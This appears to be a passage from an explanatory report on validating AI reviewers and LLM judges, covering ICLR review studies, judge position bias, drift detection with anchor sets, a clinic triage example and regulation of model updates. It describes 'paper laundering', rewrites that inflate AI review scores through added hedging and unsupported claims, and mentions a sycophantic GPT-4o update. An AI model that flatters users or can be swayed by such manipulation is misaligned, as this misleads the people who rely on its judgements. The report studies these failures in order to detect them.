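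In one study, AI systems reviewed 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The similarity between different reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and wording. The scores that the AI systems gave the papers correlated with each other at 0.49 but with the human scores at only 0.15. A second AI review therefore adds less new information than a second human review would.

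To test the second condition, they had models rewrite the papers using the original AI review, without new experiments or human checking. They call this "paper laundering". The rewrites cost about $0.25 each and raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale, across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better score, but many of the edits only added hedging or emphasis, and some of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

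They also compared how well scores from human and AI-generated reviews predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers with at least one of each. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in judgement, because most of these papers presumably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average less noisy and gives it more influence on the decision.

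Human reviewing is erratic as well. In experiments where two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Baumann and colleagues reply that different reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a model used everywhere repeats its mistakes across all reviews. Guo's results add another concern, because an update to a widely used model would simultaneously change the standard for every paper it reviews.

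Baumann and colleagues' finding that GPT models score papers too high is already out of date. The models in their simulation gave an average score of 7.3, compared with 4.3 for people, while the newer GPT models in Guo's study rejected most award winners. The studies used different prompts and rating scales, but a conference that had lowered scores to correct for the older models could have lowered scores from the newer ones that were already too low. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test how easily authors can manipulate an AI system, measure how often it reports false errors, and publish its prompts and model version before using it. Since a new version can behave so differently, conferences would need to repeat these tests after each update.

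They point to two experiments as better approaches. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns reviewers to work unaided, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and the organisers who assess the reviews don't know what help, if any, each reviewer had. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to the human reviews, and asks them how accurate the AI reviews are.

### Why decided papers are poor test cases

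Researchers often test AI reviewers on papers whose decisions are already public, which gives them a reference answer immediately. But the model's training data may include the papers, their authors' names or the decisions.

Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named every first author correctly. Neither claimed to recognise any of 20 invented titles. They recognised some papers that ICLR had rejected and some that the authors had withdrawn. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60 papers, and Opus 4.6 recognised one. Removing the authors' names from a paper therefore doesn't guarantee an anonymous review by a recent Claude model.

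Recognising a paper does not necessarily change the verdict. Opus 5.5 reported in its reviews that it recognised 14 of the older papers. It accepted five of them, the number Guo expected from its treatment of similar papers it did not report recognising. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of their test papers, but when it reported remembering a paper's decision, it was right no more often than chance. It also predicted acceptance as well for papers it didn't recognise as for those it did.

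Opus 4.6, by contrast, claimed in its reviews to recognise 11 of the older papers and accepted all 11, where Guo expected it to accept about five. ICLR had rejected three of them and one had been withdrawn, so the model was not simply recalling the decisions. It may not have remembered the papers at all, because it also claimed to recognise 19 of the new submissions, which all first appeared online three to nine months after its release. It accepted 15 of those. Perhaps papers that resemble good work seem familiar to it.

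These results are weak evidence that memory inflates scores, but they show that researchers can't assume memory has no effect, or that its effect is the same in every version. A newer version has usually been trained on more recent material, so researchers who compare versions on decided papers can confuse a change in judgement with a change in training data. The size of the drift also depended on the choice of papers, and the Opus gap was only 14 points on 21 decided papers that neither version claimed in its review to recognise. Reviewing papers before their decisions exist at least ensures that no model has had access to the outcome.

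### Tests awaiting the December decisions

ICLR plans to announce its final decisions on 16 December 2026. Guo chose the remaining analyses in advance and recorded them with public timestamps so nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

Three of the tests measure how useful each model is. One compares the AUC of a model's percentiles with that of a single human's initial score. The model counts as comparable if the two differ by up to 0.05, and as better or worse if they differ by at least 0.10. Another checks whether the percentiles add anything to the average human score. The third uses the ratings alone, which count as informative if their AUC is at least 0.70 and uninformative if it is 0.60 or less. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have reviewed 1,000 randomly drawn submissions for these tests, and Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have reviewed smaller sets.

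A separate test will check whether a cut-off set for each version, such as its own top 30%, matches the decisions better than its raw ratings do.

The remaining test bears directly on whether the later versions are better reviewers. It compares how well Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 rank the decided papers, using up to 200 random submissions, and does the same for the two Gemini models with 60, which is probably too few to detect a small difference. A clearly higher AUC for Opus 5.5 would mean that it is both stricter and better at identifying which papers the conference accepts. If the two Opus models have similar AUCs, the update moved the cut-off for acceptance without improving the ranking.

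## Validation against evidence from outside the model

ICLR's final decisions will give Guo a standard that the tested models did not produce, but other language models may have influenced those decisions. If reviewers used models as much as they seem to have the year before, some decisions will rest partly on a model's review, and a tested model could match them because its judgments resemble another model's.

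### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if its standard doesn't come from the tested model or from models likely to share its errors, and if the people judging the result have no stake in it. Repeated runs and written explanations fail the first condition because they come from the tested model. A model from another company is only a little better, since accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. Human verdicts can also fail if people saw the model's answer before giving their own.

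People with a stake in a test's result can bias it without falsifying anything. A company that sells a grading tool might leave out difficult essays, or choose the pass mark after seeing the scores. American bank regulators recommend "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. OpenAI's expert testers lacked that influence when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite their doubts.

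Many studies don't check a model's decisions against outside evidence. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges in healthcare. Thirteen of the studies had no human experts validate the judge, and the median number of experts was three.

### Facts, outcomes and expert panels

Known facts are the quickest standard to apply, and they are hard to dispute when the question is settled. But the model may have seen the answers in training, as some Claude models had probably seen older ICLR papers, and shortcuts can score well against an answer key. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that rules that ignored the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. It therefore helps to score a trivial rule, such as always answering "no", on the same cases as the model.

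Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, are closer to what the decision-maker cares about, but they can take so long to arrive that the provider has already retired the version that made the decision. The decision also affects which outcomes can be observed. If a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants and 57 repay, it doesn't learn whether the other 40 would have repaid. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject, though this is expensive. Information about the outcome can also leak into the case the model is given. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies sepsis from records that already show the patient receiving antibiotics.

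Expert panels can judge any case straight away, including cases with no later outcome. But experts disagree, as the anaesthetists did, and can share outdated habits, as the Greek endocrinologists may have done. Recording every expert's verdict, not just the majority's, at least shows which cases divided them. Where outcomes later become known, they can be used to check the panel as well as the model.

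### Repeatable judges with a strong bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested whether LLM judges that choose consistently also choose well. In March and April 2026, they had 21 judges from nine providers choose between paired answers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The pairs came from three public test sets: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer).

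To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the answer in first position half the time, and the bias is the distance from 50%. These three judges show how repeatability can mislead:

| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench (1 = perfect) | Position bias on MT-Bench | Kappa with the correct answers on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 0.29 |
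| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study but one of the least accurate on JudgeBench. Repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but right only half the time.

The judges' ranking also depended on the test set. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences on MT-Bench moved a judge many places.

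The paper's most prominent result is less convincing. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement of about one-third. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but chance agreement of one-third would give it a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. The rest of the gap is probably because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the average gap was about 10 points.

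Norman and colleagues recommend five steps before anyone uses an LLM judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar measure next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the service can't return a stored answer.
4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
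5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 10 points before calling the judge reliable.

The "minimum viable validation protocol" is a starting point. A school could complete all five steps without testing the judge on any of its own essays, and a judge that marks far too harshly could pass, because comparing pairs of answers doesn't reveal severity. For decisions about one applicant or patient, the equivalent of step 2 is to swap the order of the permitted answers. Step 3 is impossible on models without a working temperature control, though the repeated runs are still useful.

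### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Suppose an LLM judge scores a company's chatbot every day and the average score starts to fall. Either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become harsher. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-scored cases that the judge regularly rescores. Changes to the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed.

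Checking this continuously is difficult because an ordinary test at the 5% level can raise a false alarm by chance each time someone runs it. Over 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). In Li's simulations, a rolling test of this kind raised an alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

Li replaces the repeated test with a running bet. The software starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the judge has become harsher. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the judge's score and the human score on the $i$-th rescored anchor, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and let $q$ be the average gap at the start. Each result multiplies the money by

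$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(q - g_i)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the software chooses before it sees $g_i$. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap still averages $q$, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair.

A gambler who starts a fair game with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units. If the chance were higher, gamblers who stopped at 100 would leave with more than one unit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. The limit holds no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone checks the total, so the team can check after every anchor. With five scoring criteria, Li runs ten bets, one on "harsher" and one on "more lenient" for each criterion. Sounding an alarm when any bet reaches 100 units keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

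If the judge becomes harsher, the money grows. For example, if $q$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1 and the gap on every anchor falls to 0.4, the money grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 units after 49 anchors. If the judge rescores one anchor for every five chatbot answers, the alarm goes off after 245 answers.

The guarantee depends on $q$ being the unchanged judge's true average. If the judge's scores vary between runs, a single set of starting scores could give a slightly wrong $q$, and even a small error would cause a false alarm if the bet ran long enough. Averaging several runs at the start reduces this risk.

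Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through simulated streams of 1,200 items.

| Anchors | Items between rescorings | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4 of 60 streams | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The set size and the rescoring rate rose together, so these results can't show how much each contributed. After the change, the judge rescored anchors about 45 times in the smallest design and 180 times in the largest.

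A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it also lowered the chatbot's scores and so could set off the product alarm. Li's rule identifies the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the product alarm within a set number of items. With a limit of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and all 120 streams of summaries. The product had also deteriorated in half of those streams, which the rule doesn't report, so a team has to recheck the product after recalibrating the judge. When only the product deteriorated, the system caught it in 41 of 60 streams of chatbot answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. Monitoring cost roughly two-thirds as much as having the expensive judge score every item.

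### How many anchors are enough

For yes-or-no verdicts, a simpler calculation gives a minimum size for the anchor set. Suppose a provider releases a new version and every verdict that changes goes from accept to reject. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all $k$ changes going the same way would be $2 \times 0.5^k$. This is 0.063 for five changes and 0.031 for six, so a two-sided sign test at the 5% level needs at least six changed verdicts.

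Six changes are a large share of a small anchor set. The last column gives the true rate of one-way change that the test would detect about 80% of the time.

| Anchors | Six changes as a share of the set | True rate detected about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 37% |
| 50 | 12% | 15% |
| 100 | 6% | 8% |
| 200 | 3% | 4% |

A team with 20 anchors could easily miss an update that makes the model reject an extra fifth of all applicants. Detecting a shift in scores takes fewer cases than detecting a shift in verdicts, which is why 20 essays were enough to reveal most of the large shifts in essay grading.

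When changes go both ways, the test needs more of them to detect a shift. Eight changes to rejection and two to acceptance give a p-value of 0.11, while nine and one give 0.02. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare neighbouring model versions. The test detects only a net shift, so it finds no difference if an update turns 20 acceptances into rejections and 20 rejections into acceptances, although 40 people have a different result. The team should therefore also check whether the total number of changes exceeds what ordinary variation between runs would produce.

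The choice of anchors matters as much as their number. If the old version rejects every anchor, the set can't show that the new version is harsher. Cases near the cut-off are the most sensitive to an update, but a set made up mostly of them will exaggerate how many ordinary decisions the update changes. The anchors also have to stay private so that they don't end up in a future model's training data.

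### A validation from start to finish

Suppose a skin clinic wants a model to sort doctors' referral letters into urgent and routine. The clinic first writes down the intended use. The model will sort letters about adults, a dermatologist will still see every patient, and letters about children will go to a member of staff.

The clinic then collects 1,000 consecutive letters that have never been public, so that ambiguous cases stay in the sample. It removes everything added after each letter arrived, so that later test results don't reveal the answer. Three dermatologists from another hospital, who have no connection with the project, classify each letter without seeing the model's answers. The clinic uses 600 letters to develop the prompt and the decision rule, and doesn't use the other 400 until the final test.

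The model answers each letter five times. To turn five answers into one decision, the clinic has to compare the costs of the two possible errors. It decides that treating an urgent patient as routine is 20 times as bad as the reverse. If a letter has probability $p$ of being urgent, marking it routine has an expected cost of $20p$ and marking it urgent has an expected cost of $1-p$. Urgent is the better choice when

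$$20p > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

In the development set, 450 letters got no urgent answers, and the panel considered three of them urgent (0.7%). Another 50 got exactly one urgent answer, and the panel considered six of those urgent (12%). A letter therefore goes into the urgent queue if even one of its five answers is urgent, although a majority vote would have put it in the routine queue.

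The clinic sets its pass mark before unlocking the final 400 letters, 60 of which the panel considers urgent. The model may miss at most two urgent letters and may mark at most 30% of the routine ones as urgent. Without the limit on routine letters, a model that always answered "urgent" would pass. The clinic's current staff sort the same letters for comparison. Even if the model misses none of the 60 urgent letters, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%, the upper limit with 95% confidence. The clinic would need about 300 urgent letters without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%.

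If the model passes, it runs for two months alongside the existing process without affecting any patient. McKinney and colleagues place this kind of silent trial after tests on past records and before a randomised comparison with routine care. The clinic uses a snapshot of the model and records its name, the prompt, the reasoning setting, the order of the options and the five-answer rule. It also keeps 100 of the development letters as an anchor set.

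The clinic retests whenever there is a new model version, a retirement notice, an edited prompt, a new letter template, an alarm from the anchors or a cancer found in the routine queue. It can start with the anchors, but a new version also needs a final test on new letters, because staff who have studied the old results may have adjusted the prompt to suit those results.

### Cost and unreliable experts

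Such a validation is expensive, mainly because of the experts' time. At two minutes per letter, three dermatologists would spend a total of 100 hours on the clinic's 1,000 letters. Much of that work is needed only once, because the clinic can reuse the verdicts on the anchors for every update. The effort can also be scaled to the stakes, and the Federal Reserve's guidance allows lighter checks for models that matter little to a bank's business. A small clinic may still be unable to afford full validation every few months. It could share the work with other clinics or stay on one snapshot for as long as the provider offers it. If it can do neither, it doesn't have the evidence it needs to let the model sort patients.

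Human standards are also unreliable, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy. If three experts on a panel are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority decision is right about 94% of the time. A perfect model would then agree with the panel on only about 94% of cases, and a model that agreed on 97% would have to repeat some of the panel's mistakes. Later outcomes can help identify those mistakes.

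Li's method can detect a change in the judge even if the human verdicts are wrong, as long as they stay fixed. It compares the judge's current distance from the human scores with its earlier distance, so human scores that are always a little too generous don't cause a false alarm. If the organisation's own standards change, however, experts have to label the anchors again.

A panel of experts cannot supply the right decision on questions without an agreed answer, such as the transfusion case. A validation can still check whether a fair number of experts would make the same choice as the model, and whether the model's answer mentions that experts disagree.

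### What regulators require when a model changes

American bank guidance describes a thorough process for validating models but doesn't cover language models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current version on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. Under this guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it afterwards, including when a vendor supplies it. How often they revalidate it depends partly on how often and how much it changes. The guidance is not binding, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, although banks should still apply suitable controls to both. The agencies plan to request information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

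The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new submissions. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, Healthcare Dive reports. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of specific modifications, according to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025). A manufacturer would therefore probably struggle to get advance approval for whatever language model its supplier releases next.

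The EU AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". The Commission notes that this text does not yet include amendments made in 2026. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the provider specified and assessed them in advance.

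CERRE considers a vendor of hiring software that replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, significantly changing the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether such updates were anticipated in the first assessment. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, but doesn't mention a new language model. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

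These duties do not apply yet. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses in areas such as hiring and education (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Mondaq, *EU AI Act*). A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. Except in biometrics, providers of the first group of systems carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body, so the people judging the result may have a stake in it.

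An update can also cause problems in systems that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk, and a second system uses that estimate to warn staff when a patient is deteriorating. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives risk scores unlike those it was validated on, and its warnings may become less reliable.
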